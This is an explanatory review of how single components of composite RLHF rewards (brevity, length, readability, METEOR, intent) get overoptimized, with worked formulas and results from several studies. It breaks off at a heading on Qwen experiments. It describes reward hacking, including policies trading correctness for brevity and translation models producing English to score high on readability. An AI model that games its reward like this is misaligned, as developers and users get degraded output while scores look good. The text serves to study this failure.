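# Overoptimization of Individual Components in Composite Reward Models

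## Composite rewards and what it means to overoptimize them

Developers usually finish training a language model by having it write replies, scoring them automatically, and adjusting the model to make high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. The score is often a composite reward, which is a sum of components that may measure correctness, length and safety. No component measures exactly what the developer wants, and each tracks it over only part of its range. For example, shorter replies are better up to a point, but beyond that they start to leave out the answer. Overoptimization occurs when training keeps raising a component's score past that point and the replies get worse. In a composite reward, this can happen to one component while the others are still worth raising.

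### The training procedure

Most of this work uses reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into three steps, following the recipe OpenAI established with InstructGPT in 2022. Developers first take a model trained to continue internet text and train it further on questions with good answers, so that it answers questions instead of just continuing them. Next, people compare pairs of replies to the same prompt, and developers use their choices to train a reward model, which is a language model modified to give each reply a single score. The usual method, the Bradley–Terry model, fits the scores so that the difference between them determines the probability that a person prefers one reply to the other. A difference of 1 corresponds to a 73% chance that a person prefers the higher-scoring reply.

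Reinforcement learning is the last stage. The language model, now called the policy, writes replies to a large set of prompts. The reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes the policy more likely to produce replies that scored well. A simple program, such as one that checks a mathematical answer or counts words, can replace the reward model for part of the scoring.

Developers rarely let the policy chase the score freely. In the standard objective, as Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) set it out in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a penalty holds the policy near its starting point:

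training reward = r(x, y) − λ log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

Here x is the prompt, y the reply, r the reward, π the policy, π₀ the starting model, and λ the strength of the penalty. If the policy is twice as likely as the starting model to write a reply, the penalty on that reply is λ log 2, or about 0.69λ. The logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities, averaged over the policy's own replies, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero when the models agree, grows as they differ more, and is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. The penalty is there because a reward model learns from a limited range of text. Wang and colleagues describe how strong optimization moves the policy into regions where the reward model saw few examples and superficial traits dominate the score.

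Two algorithms for the last step recur throughout the literature, PPO (proximal policy optimization) and GRPO (group relative policy optimization). Both work with an advantage, meaning how much better a reply did than expected, because a raw score of 7 says little until one knows whether 5 or 9 was normal. PPO trains an extra network, the value model, to predict the expected reward. GRPO needs no such network. It samples a group of replies to the same prompt and compares them with each other, by the formula that Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) give in *GDPO*, a paper from the chip maker NVIDIA:

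A = (R − mean of R in the group) / (standard deviation of R in the group)

Three replies with rewards of 1, 2 and 3 have a mean reward of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, so their advantages are −1, 0 and +1. The update makes the third reply more likely and the first less likely. Both algorithms also clip the update, so once a token's probability has moved by a set fraction, often around 20%, moving it further in the favoured direction doesn't increase the objective any more in that round.

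### Several scores in one number

A single reward model must capture everything people like about a reply in one learned number. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2023) explains that developers split the reward into separate scores because these measure behaviour in finer detail and because a developer can retrain or replace one without changing the rest. Some scores need no learned model. In their mathematics experiments, Liu and colleagues gave one point for a correct final answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word), and for programming tasks they added a score for code that ran without errors.

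The algorithms above need one number per reply, so the developer adds the components up, with a weight on each:

R(x, y) = Σᵢ wᵢ rᵢ(x, y)

With the KL penalty, the quantity that training maximizes becomes

Σᵢ wᵢ rᵢ(x, y) − λ log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

The weights wᵢ normally stay fixed for the whole run, but the strictness λ can change. Moskovitz and colleagues raised it whenever the KL divergence exceeded a target and lowered it otherwise. Papers on the subject still start from the weighted sum in 2026. For example, *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) starts there and treats the KL penalty as optional.

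Suppose a user asks an assistant when the corner pharmacy closes today, and the developer scores the reply for relevance and brevity, each from 0 to 1, with equal weights. A long paragraph that gives the closing time, the week's opening hours and some advice on prescriptions might score 0.9 for relevance and 0.3 for brevity. "It closes at six" scores higher on brevity without losing relevance. "It closes" is even shorter, but useless. Brevity is a good guide to quality until the reply omits the closing time, but the brevity score does not show where that happens.

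### Overoptimization of a single reward

Overoptimization is older than composite rewards. It is an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Lambert distinguishes it from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimized policy gets better at what the reward measures, even on new prompts, but the reward measures the wrong thing.

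The first careful measurements of how far a policy can go before this happens date from 2022, on models that are now small and old. To trace the whole curve, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, needed quality ratings for far more replies than they could afford to show to people. They replaced the human rater with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of replies, always marking the one with the higher gold score as better. They kept a tenth of the pairs for validation and trained smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. Then they optimized a policy against a proxy and recorded its proxy and gold scores.

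They optimized in two ways. The first, best-of-n selection, leaves the policy unchanged, samples n replies and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The resulting KL divergence is exactly log n − (n − 1)/n. The second was reinforcement learning with PPO, in most runs without a KL penalty. Under both, the proxy score kept climbing while the gold score rose, levelled off and then fell.

One riddle from their appendix gives the flavour: what is full of holes but still holds water? The best of 10 replies by the proxy's lights was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a muddled sentence about a tornado, which the proxy rated at 0.90 and the gold model at −0.34. (Single questions are noisy. With 30,000 samples the winner was a reply about potholes, and its gold score was higher than the sponge's.)

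Averaged over many prompts the pattern is clean enough to fit with a formula. KL divergence behaves like a squared distance, so Gao and colleagues worked with its square root, d = √KL, and set the gold score of the starting model to zero. The curves that fitted best were

best-of-n selection: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Both α and β are constants that one fits to the data, and they differ between the two methods and from one reward model to another. Roughly, α is how fast the gold score improves with distance and β how fast that improvement wears out. (The β here has nothing to do with the KL penalty.)

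The peak of each curve is where its slope is zero. For best-of-n selection, R = αd − βd², the slope is α − 2βd, and the peak lies at

d = α/2β

where the gold score is α²/4β. One caption in the paper labels α/2β as the maximum score; it is the distance at which the maximum occurs. For reinforcement learning, R = αd − βd log d. The slope is α − β log d − β, which is zero when log d = α/β − 1, so the peak lies at

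d = exp(α/β − 1)

and the gold score there is β times that distance.

With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold score under best-of-n selection peaks at 1 when d = 2, a KL divergence of 4 nats. By the formula for KL, that means choosing the best of about 147 replies. Choosing from about 22,000 replies raises d to 3 and lowers the gold score to 0.75. For reinforcement learning, with invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.4, the gold score peaks at 1.79 when d = exp(1.5) ≈ 4.48, or 20 nats. It falls to 1.35 at d = 8 and to zero, its value before training, at d ≈ 12.2.

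The second curve is flat near its peak. At d = 3 the gold score is already 1.68, about 94% of the maximum, at less than half the KL divergence, so stopping somewhat early loses little. But the location of the peak is an exponential function of α/β, which makes it sensitive to small changes in either coefficient. Reducing β from 0.4 to 0.35 moves the peak from 20 nats to 41. In Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning runs, larger reward models had smaller values of β and nearly the same α, so a policy trained against a better reward model can reach a higher KL divergence before quality declines. The size of the policy mattered much less. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold scores at almost the same KL divergence, though two sizes are not many to generalize from.

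Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true quality mainly to the proxy's failure outside its training range. If the proxy were true quality plus well-behaved random noise, selecting on it would waste some effort on the noise, but true quality could only flatten, never fall. They give the example of a reward model trained on comparisons in which the longer answer was always better. The model then gives longer answers higher scores without limit, even at lengths where more words no longer help.

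The best-of-n formula has stronger evidence behind it. The researchers chose it using data up to n = 1,000, then found that it predicted results up to n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning cannot be right very close to the start, where it implies an infinite slope, but it has also worked for other methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied it to methods that learn directly from preference pairs, without a separate reward model. With GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score, its fitting error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence. None of these results measure the gap between the gold model and people. The gold model is itself a reward model, here from the same family as the proxies, and has its own faults.

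### Where adding scores makes it harder

Gao and colleagues locate the peak in true quality by its distance from the starting model. When a reward combines several scores, it is more useful to locate the peak on each score's own scale. Moskovitz and colleagues, who studied composite rewards in a small dialogue experiment on GPT-2, coined the term "proxy point" for the value of a component beyond which raising it further lowers true quality. In the pharmacy example, the proxy point for brevity is the brevity score of a reply about as long as "It closes at six".

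A developer with one reward and an occasional human rating can at least stop when the ratings fall, which is expensive but works. With a sum of rewards, the developer first has to find out which component changed. The long paragraph about the pharmacy scores 0.9 for relevance and 0.3 for brevity, while a curt "Depends" might score 0.2 and 1.0. Both total 1.2, so GRPO treats them identically, even though only the first answers the question. *BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on image captioning, proves in general that if the rest of the group is unchanged, any two sets of component scores with the same weighted sum produce the same advantage. In the usual set-up, that one advantage applies to every token of the reply, as *CorrGRPO* (2026) explains, so the update cannot credit the words that answered the question separately from the words that saved space.

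The same is true of a whole training run. If the average total climbs from 1.2 to 1.5, relevance may have risen by 0.3, or brevity may have risen by 0.5 while relevance fell by 0.2. Developers can see which component moved by logging each one separately, and Liu and colleagues plot theirs that way. But developers can't tell from the log whether the change still helped, and the policy update still uses only the sum.

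It can also be hard to choose when to stop training, because components may stop being useful at different times. Suppose that rewarding relevance improves the replies until step 800, while rewarding brevity helps only until step 200 and does harm afterwards. A developer who stops at step 200 gives up most of the possible gain in relevance, while one who stops at step 800 gets a policy that picks out the right subject but answers in fragments. Stopping in between loses some of the gain in relevance and still allows some of the harm from brevity. A smaller weight on brevity can delay the harm, but the right weight then depends on how long the run lasts. Moskovitz and colleagues criticize fixed weights for this reason, since weights tuned for one training duration may not suit another.

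The KL penalty does not solve this problem, because it is also a single number. It limits how far the policy moves in total, regardless of which component the movement serves. When Gao and colleagues varied the penalty, the gold score at a given KL divergence did not change, and the effect resembled stopping early. They warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings. If it holds, a stricter penalty on a composite reward amounts to stopping earlier for every component at once, including those that could still improve a lot. A developer who wants brevity to stop at its proxy point while relevance continues needs a separate limit for each, which constrained training provides.

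## Measuring where each component stops helping

A developer who wants a separate limit for each component must first find where each one stops helping. The obvious way is to train a policy to maximize one component, periodically measure quality by some other means, and record the component's value when quality peaks. Moskovitz and colleagues did this for two components of a dialogue reward. They then estimated where quality peaks when both components vary together and used that estimate in their later training, although they had less evidence for it than for the individual peaks.

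### Ten runs on GPT-2

The policy was GPT-2, a small language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Its task was to read a snippet from DailyDialog, a collection of transcribed conversations between people, and write the next utterance. With a context window of five, the dataset has about 35,000 utterances for training and 3,000 each for validation and testing. Both components compare the model's reply with a reference reply, which is what the person in the transcript said next.

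One component is METEOR, a machine translation metric that scores a reply higher for sharing words and synonyms with the reference and for similar phrasing. The other component, intent, uses a classifier built on the language model RoBERTa to sort utterances into categories such as informing, questioning and directing. A reply scores 1 if its category matches the reference's and 0 otherwise, so an average intent score of 0.48 means that 48% of replies matched.

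Either score might mislead at high values. In one test snippet, a speaker says they had really wanted to get into NYU. The reference reply expresses sympathy, but a friend could just as well have asked what happened. A policy that learns to match the transcript's intent more often is getting better at guessing what one person happened to say, which is only partly the same as replying well.

Moskovitz and colleagues trained policies with PPO on one component at a time, without a KL penalty. They used five random seeds for each of the two components, and each run took 8 to 10 hours on a single A100 GPU. During training they recorded both component scores, the KL divergence from the original GPT-2, and a separate evaluation score.

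They plotted the evaluation score against the component score, averaged over the five seeds. The plots cover component scores from roughly 0.44 to 0.50 for intent and 0.18 to 0.23 for METEOR. In both, the evaluation score rises, peaks and falls, and the peak marks the proxy point. If a measurement of intent uses all 3,000 test utterances, its standard error from chance alone is about 0.009, or around a seventh of the plotted range. Averaging over seeds reduces that error, but an intent proxy point is still reliable to about two decimal places at most.

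A third plot, of evaluation score against KL divergence, has the same shape. Gao and colleagues' results would predict this, but it makes the other two plots harder to interpret. The component score and the KL divergence rise together during training, so the curve for intent doesn't isolate the effect of intent. The changes in quality it shows may also reflect the policy's drift away from ordinary GPT-2 text.

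### What the evaluation score measures

Human ratings would have cost too much, so Moskovitz and colleagues built their evaluation score from six automatic metrics:

evaluation = ½ [(s + r + b)/3 + (u + v + m)/3]

The first three, SacreBLEU (s), ROUGE-2 (r) and BLEU (b), measure how many short word sequences the reply shares with the reference. The other three are meant to capture diversity. Two (u and v) count different three-word sequences in the model's output, and the third (m) is the length of its longest reply. The researchers rescaled each metric to run from 0 to 1, using the lowest and highest values from the ten single-component runs.

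Because of this rescaling, an evaluation score of 0.65 has no meaning outside the experiment. The rescaling also inflates small differences. In the paper's later comparison of training methods, average BLEU stayed between about 0.0024 and 0.0034, which is close to no overlap, yet BLEU makes up a sixth of the total score, the same as each of the other five metrics. A policy whose longest reply went from the bottom to the top of the observed range would gain 0.17 from that alone, while the evaluation scores plotted for the METEOR experiment span only about 0.10.

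The researchers say they looked for a metric that obeyed Goodhart's law for both METEOR and intent, and did not try to model human preference. That is reasonable in a study of how to handle overoptimization, which needs a metric that eventually falls. But it means that the two peaks exist partly because of how they chose the metric. The experiment can show that a developer who has such a metric can locate the peaks, but it is not evidence that people would find GPT-2's replies worse once the intent score passes 0.48.

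The sample replies in the appendix show the gap. In one snippet, a doctor hears about a patient's sore throat and headache and says that an examination is necessary. The patient speaks next. One policy wrote "What is your condition? Do you have any fever?", which is something the doctor would say, and received an evaluation score of 0.70. Another wrote that it really didn't feel good at all, as a patient might, and received 0.66. A third asked what was wrong with the other speaker's food and received 0.67. The intent component did better here, giving the patient's complaint a 1 and the other two replies a 0.

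### Estimating both points together

The best value for one component may depend on the others. To allow for this, Moskovitz and colleagues plotted the measurements from all ten runs in three dimensions, with intent on one axis, METEOR on another and the evaluation score as the height. By default they used 20 evaluations per run, or about 200 points in all. They then fitted a surface to these points by least squares, using a degree-10 polynomial in the intent and METEOR scores.

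A polynomial of that degree can vary wildly where there are no data to constrain it. The researchers therefore estimated how densely the points covered each part of the plane and hid the surface wherever coverage was sparse, a procedure they call purely heuristic. They took the coordinates of the highest remaining point as the proxy points, reading them off the plotting grid after finding that a numerical optimizer gave almost the same answer.

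The peak of the surface differed from the two separate peaks. The constrained training that followed used thresholds of 0.48 for intent and 0.23 for METEOR. The paper marks the separate peaks only as dashed lines on the plots, but the METEOR curve turns down before it ends at about 0.23, so the joint threshold for METEOR appears to lie above the separate one. The combination is the highest point of the fitted surface, and the researchers point out that no run had reached it.

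### Interaction and spillover

Moskovitz and colleagues attribute the difference between the joint and separate peaks to correlation between the components. Two distinct effects could be behind it, and a small invented example separates them. Let a and b be two component scores that both start at 0, and let true quality be

Q = a − a² + b − b² − ab

The final term makes each component worth less when the other is already high. If b stays at 0, then Q = a − a², which peaks at a = 0.5 with a quality of 0.25. The same holds for b alone. A developer who measured each component separately would set both to 0.5 and get

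Q = 0.5 − 0.25 + 0.5 − 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.25

which is no better than raising one of them and leaving the other at zero. The best combination satisfies 1 − 2a − b = 0 and 1 − 2b − a = 0. The solution is a = b = 1/3, where Q is 0.33.

This interaction is in true quality, so it depends on what makes a reply good and not on how training works. The interaction term could also be +ab instead of −ab. The components would then reinforce each other, and the joint peak would move out to a = b = 1, where Q is 1, while the separate peaks stayed at 0.5. A METEOR threshold above its separate peak would fit that pattern better.

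Spillover is a fact about training. Suppose that when a developer trains only a, b rises by half as much, because replies that score well on one tend to score well on the other. Then b = a/2, and along the path of that run

Q = 1.5a − 1.75a²

which peaks at a = 3/7, or about 0.43. The formula for quality is the same as before, but the measured proxy point of a has moved from 0.50 to 0.43, because part of the harm at higher values now comes from b. Without the interaction, spillover moves the measured point the other way. Quality along the path is then 1.5a − 1.25a², which peaks at 0.60, as a gets the credit for improvements that b brought about.

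| Case | Peak of a when training only a | Value of a at the joint peak |
|---|---|---|
| Neither effect | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Interaction only (−ab) | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Spillover only (b = a/2) | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Both | 0.43 | 0.33 |

If the developer can set the two scores independently, the joint peak depends only on the interaction, while the separate peak also depends on the correlation between the scores. Either effect can make the peaks differ, so a difference does not show that correlation caused it. To show that, the researchers would have needed to vary the correlation, for instance by replacing METEOR with a component that correlates more or less strongly with intent, and check whether the peaks moved. They did not do this. Their practical advice still holds, because separate measurements can give the wrong pair of thresholds whichever effect is responsible.

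### How well the runs pin down the joint peak

The harder problem is that all ten runs pursued a single component, whereas the joint peak describes what happens when a policy has a lot of both. The invented example shows what can go wrong. Suppose that the developer does one run on a, with b following at half the rate, and one on b, with a following at half the rate. The first run visits only points where b = a/2, and the second only points where a = b/2. Now take the expression

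(b − a/2)(a − b/2)

It is zero at every point that either run visits, so adding any multiple of it to Q leaves every measurement unchanged. Adding it twice gives

Q′ = a + b − 2a² − 2b² + 1.5ab

Q′ agrees exactly with Q on all the data, but it peaks at a = b = 0.4 instead of 1/3, and its interaction term is positive, while Q's is negative. The developer could not determine which formula is right from any number of further evaluations along the two paths. One run that raised a and b equally would distinguish them, because on that path Q is 2a − 3a² and Q′ is 2a − 2.5a².

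A polynomial of degree 10 in two variables is far more flexible, with 66 coefficients. If each of the ten GPT-2 runs had traced a straight line across the plane, multiplying the equations of the ten lines together would give a polynomial of degree 10 that is zero on all of them. Adding any multiple of it to the fitted surface would change the surface between the lines without changing the fit to the data. Real training paths bend and jitter, so the actual data constrain the surface more, and the mask excludes the regions with the least data. Still, the choice between candidate surfaces depends in large part on the wobble in individual runs.

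Moskovitz and colleagues refitted the surface with 10 and then 5 evaluations per run to test its sensitivity to having fewer. They report that its basic structure survived and its highest point stayed in the region where both scores are high. With 5 per run there are about 50 points for 66 coefficients, so infinitely many polynomials fit the data equally well, and the fitting software determines which one is chosen. The check is mildly reassuring about the number of evaluations but doesn't test the choice of runs, since all three fits used the same ten runs. The constrained runs later provided a more direct test by training policies towards the estimated combination and measuring how they scored.

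### Length against a stronger judge

A larger experiment provides stronger evidence that single components have proxy points even when researchers haven't chosen the evaluator to produce them. In *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment*, Kim and Seo (2024) trained LLaMA-2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta, on simple, explicitly defined rewards. Their gold model was StarlingRM-34B, a 34-billion-parameter reward model that they chose because it led a standard reward-model benchmark at the time. They used it to score the policy's replies to 805 prompts every 500 steps, in runs of up to 5,000 steps. Their runs kept a KL penalty, unlike the GPT-2 runs.

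The length component was the number of words divided by 100. When the policy was trained on length alone, its gold model score rose for the first 1,000 to 1,500 steps and then fell steadily, while its length score kept rising. Singhal and colleagues had earlier found that a length reward reproduces much of the benefit of RLHF. Kim and Seo suggest that the results differ because those earlier runs lasted at most 400 steps. Stopping before the decline makes the component look harmless.

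Spillover can also be measured directly in the replies. On the Anthropic-HH dataset of helpfulness prompts, training on length raised the average reply from 126 tokens to 351. It also raised the rate of repeated four-word sequences from 0.05 to 0.32 and cut the share of on-topic sentences from 85.9% to 76.5%. The gold model may well have penalized the repetition and digressions more than the length itself. A policy trained directly on the gold model's score wrote replies of 220 tokens, still well above the original 126, with little more repetition than before. This suggests that the point at which extra length stops helping depends a good deal on what the policy adds.

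Kim and Seo tested this by adding a repetition score, which is the share of three-word sequences in the reply that are distinct, and a relevance score, which measures the similarity between prompt and reply using a text retrieval model. They multiplied the scores because they found this worked better than summing them. The choice affects how much a reply gains from added length. A 100-word reply that never repeats a three-word sequence has length and repetition scores of 1. Duplicating the text raises the length score to 2 but lowers the repetition score to 100/198, so the product of the two rises only from 1 to 1.01, while an equally weighted sum would rise from 2 to about 2.5.

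With more components, the training score predicted the gold score better. The table gives the rank correlation between the two scores across a run's checkpoints, where 1 means they always rose together.

| Training reward | Anthropic-HH | AlpacaFarm |
|---|---|---|
| Length | −0.66 | −0.58 |
| Length × repetition | 0.05 | 0.63 |
| Length × repetition × relevance | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| The same, with a different rule for closed questions | 0.99 | 0.97 |

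Each figure comes from roughly ten checkpoints, so small differences mean little, but the change of sign is clear. Relevance alone did no better than length alone, and only combining them kept the gold score rising. A separate proxy point for each component cannot capture this dependence. Because the researchers multiplied the scores, these runs give no direct evidence about weighted sums.

The last row shows another problem with using a single proxy point. For closed questions, such as how many films there are in a franchise, Kim and Seo dropped the length score and rewarded similarity to a reference answer. A good answer to such a question may be three words long, while one about making a first impression may need two hundred. A proxy point for length averaged over both kinds of prompt is too high for the first and too low for the second, even if the developer has measured it perfectly.

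The point at which a component appears to stop helping also depends on the evaluator. The policy trained only on length collapsed under the gold model, but with GPT-4 as the judge it scored 67.5 on Vicuna-Bench, against 50 for the starting model. On MT-Bench, also judged by GPT-4, the score dropped from 3.9 to 3.4. Kim and Seo attribute the Vicuna-Bench result to a known bias towards long replies among language models that act as judges. A developer relying on that benchmark could have trained on length for the full run and seen no reason to stop. The turning point at 1,000 to 1,500 steps is likewise specific to one gold model and to 805 prompts that mostly test general helpfulness.

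### Proxy points below the starting value

So far each component has helped before it hurt, but this is not guaranteed. In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi (2026) shows why with a calculation small enough to check by hand. The policy can give only five outputs, each with a known true reward and a known score from each of two faulty proxies.

| Output | Starting probability | True reward | Proxy A | Proxy B |
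|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Proxy A overrates two poor outputs that the policy rarely produces. Proxy B is nearly perfect, but it gives a score of 0.90 to the worthless output that the policy produces half the time. The average true reward at the start is 0.3085.

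The optimal policy for the KL-penalized objective multiplies the starting probability of each output by exp(k × proxy score), where k is the inverse of the penalty strength, and rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. At k = 0 the policy is the starting model, and raising k corresponds to harder training. Under proxy A, the average true reward rises from 0.31 to about 0.67 and then drops to 0.40 at k = 20. The proxy's own average starts at 0.30 and is about 0.79 when true reward peaks, so its proxy point is about 0.79. Under proxy B, true reward falls as soon as k rises above 0.

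The reason lies in how a small increase in k changes the policy. It raises the probability of every output that scores above the current average on the proxy and lowers the rest, in proportion to the distance from that average. The resulting change in average true reward is therefore the covariance of true reward and proxy score over the policy's current outputs. The proxy's own average changes by the variance of its scores, which cannot be negative. On a plot of true quality against the proxy, the slope at any point is

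slope = covariance(true reward, proxy) / variance(proxy)

and the proxy point is where the covariance reaches zero. At the start the slope is about +0.96 for proxy A and −0.75 for proxy B. Raising B by 0.01 costs 0.0075 in true reward straight away.

For B, true reward improves when the policy is trained to lower the proxy, which we can do by running the same formula with negative values of k. True reward then rises to a peak of about 0.41, where the proxy averages 0.52, compared with 0.75 at the start. B has a proxy point, but the policy was already past it before training began. A developer who only trained components upwards would see true reward fall from the start, and couldn't tell from that curve how far back the peak was.

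Wahi also cites a 2025 theoretical result by Khalaf and colleagues, which identifies four ways quality can change when a system selects outputs by an imperfect score: steady improvement, improvement followed by decline, immediate decline, and decline followed by improvement. In the last case, a developer who stops at the first drop in quality would miss the later improvement. Nobody knows how common each pattern is among the components developers use, and the five-output calculation can't show this because its author chose the numbers to illustrate the problem.

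The calculation shows that a component's score does not determine quality by itself, because two policies can reach the same threshold by favouring different outputs. Wahi includes a restricted policy change that shifts probability along a fixed pattern, as a stand-in for rewriting a prompt. Under proxy A, the restricted policy ends with a proxy score of 0.792 and a true reward of 0.603. The flexible policy has a true reward of about 0.666 at nearly the same proxy score.

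The starting model matters as much as the route. Suppose an earlier round of training had cut the worthless output from 50% to 5% and moved the difference to output 2. Proxy B then has a positive covariance with true reward. Training on the same scores now raises true reward from 0.53 to nearly 0.60 before it declines, and the proxy point is at 0.79 instead of 0.52.

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, reach the same conclusion by a more general argument. They analyse policy-gradient training, the family that includes PPO and GRPO, for a simplified class of policies with one prompt and exact gradients. They prove that if a proxy is wrong only about outputs that the starting policy rarely gives, training on it stays close to training on the true reward for a limited time. The rarer those outputs are, the longer this lasts. That matches the late decline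 under proxy A, whose errors initially affect 4% of the outputs. Some errors even help, because training can stall around a mediocre output that is much more likely than the best one, and a proxy that wrongly gives the mediocre output a low score gets the policy moving again.

Their practical example is partial credit in tasks with checkable answers. Rewarding partly correct answers can hold training back if the starting model produces them noticeably more often than fully correct ones, but may not do so if the model often gets the whole answer right. Proxy points measured on one model therefore may not hold for its successor, or for the same model after another round of training.

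## Why a summed reward pushes the cheapest component furthest

In Wahi's five-output calculation, training on a single score raised that score at a rate equal to its variance over the policy's current replies. A similar rule holds for a sum of scores, which explains why brevity or formatting can be nearly perfect before correctness begins to improve.

### How fast each component rises

The optimal policy has the same form for a summed reward R as for Wahi's single proxy: each reply y gets a probability proportional to π₀(y) exp(kR(y)), where π₀ is the starting model. Raising k, which again corresponds to harder training, changes the logarithm of a reply's probability at the rate

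d log π(y) / dk = R(y) − E[R]

where E[R] is the policy's current average reward. Multiplying both sides by π(y)rᵢ(y) and adding up over all replies gives the effect on component i:

dE[rᵢ]/dk = Cov(rᵢ, R) = Σⱼ wⱼ Cov(rᵢ, rⱼ)

One term of this sum is the component's own weight times its variance. The other terms are side effects of rewarding the other components, and they can be positive or negative.

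Suppose a model attempts hard mathematics problems, and half of its replies are brief while 1% are correct. The two properties are unrelated and have equal weights in the summed reward. A pass-or-fail score that a fraction p of replies pass has a variance of p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for brevity and 0.0099 for correctness, so brevity starts rising about 25 times as fast as correctness. Half of all pairs of sampled replies differ in brevity, but most pairs give the policy no information about correctness because both replies are wrong.

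Because the two properties are independent here, training multiplies the odds of each by exp(k). At k = 2, 88% of replies are brief and 7% are correct. At k = 4.6, 99% are brief and 50% are correct. Making every reply brief while changing nothing else requires a KL divergence of log 2, or 0.69 nats, from the starting model. Making every reply correct requires log 100, or 4.6 nats. Brevity requires less divergence because half of the starting model's replies are already brief, while only 1% are correct.

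GRPO has the same bias. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) shows that in a large group, the correlation between a component and the advantage is Cov(rᵢ, R) divided by the product of the standard deviations of the component and the total. In the example, this correlation is 0.98 for brevity and 0.20 for correctness, so the advantage almost entirely reflects brevity.

They also trained small models to translate English into readable Japanese, using the sum of a translation-accuracy score and a readability score as the reward. With Llama-3.2-3B, GRPO raised readability from 0.67 to 0.90 and lowered accuracy from 0.65 to 0.60. One of its outputs was in simple English instead of Japanese, and still scored 0.99 for readability. GPT-4o-mini, acting as judge, preferred the trained policy to the original model only 36% of the time. A Japanese model, Sarashina, moved in the same direction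 on both scores, but the judge preferred its trained version 66% of the time.

Ichihara and colleagues address this by dividing each component by its own standard deviation before adding, which gives two uncorrelated components the same correlation of 0.71 with the advantage. This improved the translations, and the judge preferred the resulting Llama policy 69% of the time. But it equalizes only the components' influence, and one may still be much harder to earn than the other.

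### A choice between two strategies

Nothing so far explains why correctness would fall. If the policy could shift probability towards any individual reply, as the formula assumes, an equal sum of two pass-or-fail scores could never lower it. A correct reply earns at least 1 and an incorrect one earns at most 1, so correctness and the total cannot have a negative covariance. (With three components this protection disappears, because an incorrect reply that passes the other two earns 2.)

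A language model learns general ways of responding. It can learn to work through problems, but some of that work will end in a wrong answer. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) describes this with a small mathematical model that has two pass-or-fail reward components. The primary component scores the main task (in this example, correctness), and the auxiliary component scores a secondary property (brevity). The policy has three possible actions on a single prompt.

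One action earns nothing. The auxiliary-favouring action always earns the brevity reward, and earns the correctness reward as well with probability η. The primary-favouring action earns both rewards with probability η. Otherwise, it earns the correctness reward alone with probability ρ and nothing with probability 1 − ρ. So η measures how compatible the two components are, and ρ measures how reliably an attempt at the main task succeeds.

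Let f(1, 0) be the training reward for a reply that is correct but long, f(0, 1) the reward for one that is brief but wrong, and so on. An aggregation rule is symmetric if it treats the components interchangeably, so that f(1, 0) = f(0, 1). Both actions earn f(1, 1) equally often, and this part cancels. In the remaining cases, the auxiliary-favouring action is certain of its reward, while the primary-favouring action gets the same amount only with probability ρ. The auxiliary-favouring action therefore earns more on average, by

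(1 − η)(1 − ρ)(f(1, 0) − f(0, 0))

With η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, the two components rarely occur together and attempts at the main task usually succeed. In the table, true quality is defined as 0.9 times correctness plus 0.1 times brevity.

| | Auxiliary-favouring action | Primary-favouring action |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of correct and brief | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Probability of correct only | 0 | 0.81 |
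| Probability of brief only | 0.90 | 0 |
| Probability of neither | 0 | 0.09 |
| Average summed reward | 1.10 | 1.01 |
| Average true quality | 0.19 | 0.83 |

The auxiliary-favouring action has a summed reward 0.09 higher than the primary action's, although its true quality is 0.64 lower. Li and colleagues prove that if η and ρ are both below 1, the probability that GRPO chooses this action approaches 1, whatever the starting policy. The result covers every symmetric rule that gives a higher reward for one success than for none and never lowers the reward for an additional success. In their computation with these values, a policy that initially favours the primary action over the auxiliary one comes to favour it more strongly, and true quality rises. Then the auxiliary-favouring action gradually takes over.

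The proof assumes a very simplified form of training. There is one prompt, each action has its own parameter rather than sharing a neural network, and every update equals its expected value, with no sampling noise, clipping or KL penalty. The result also covers only where training ends, and real runs may stop well before that point because reaching it can take a very long time. In the computation above, the auxiliary-favouring action took about 10,000 updates to reach 99% probability, and in another with η = 0.8 and ρ = 0.5, it took a million.

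Much of the result also depends on the assumption that the brevity reward is certain. If the auxiliary-favouring action earned its reward only with probability σ outside the joint successes, the gap would be proportional to σ − ρ. The policy would then prefer whichever action earned its reward more reliably, which would be the primary-favouring action whenever ρ exceeded σ.

Whether this does harm depends on what the developer wants. Li and colleagues consider a true quality that weights correctness by w and brevity by v, with w > v. They show that the auxiliary-favouring action is worse exactly when ρw > v. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, it is worse whenever ρ exceeds 1/9. When the model solves a problem less often than that, giving up quickly is the better policy by the developer's own standard.

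### The experiments on Qwen

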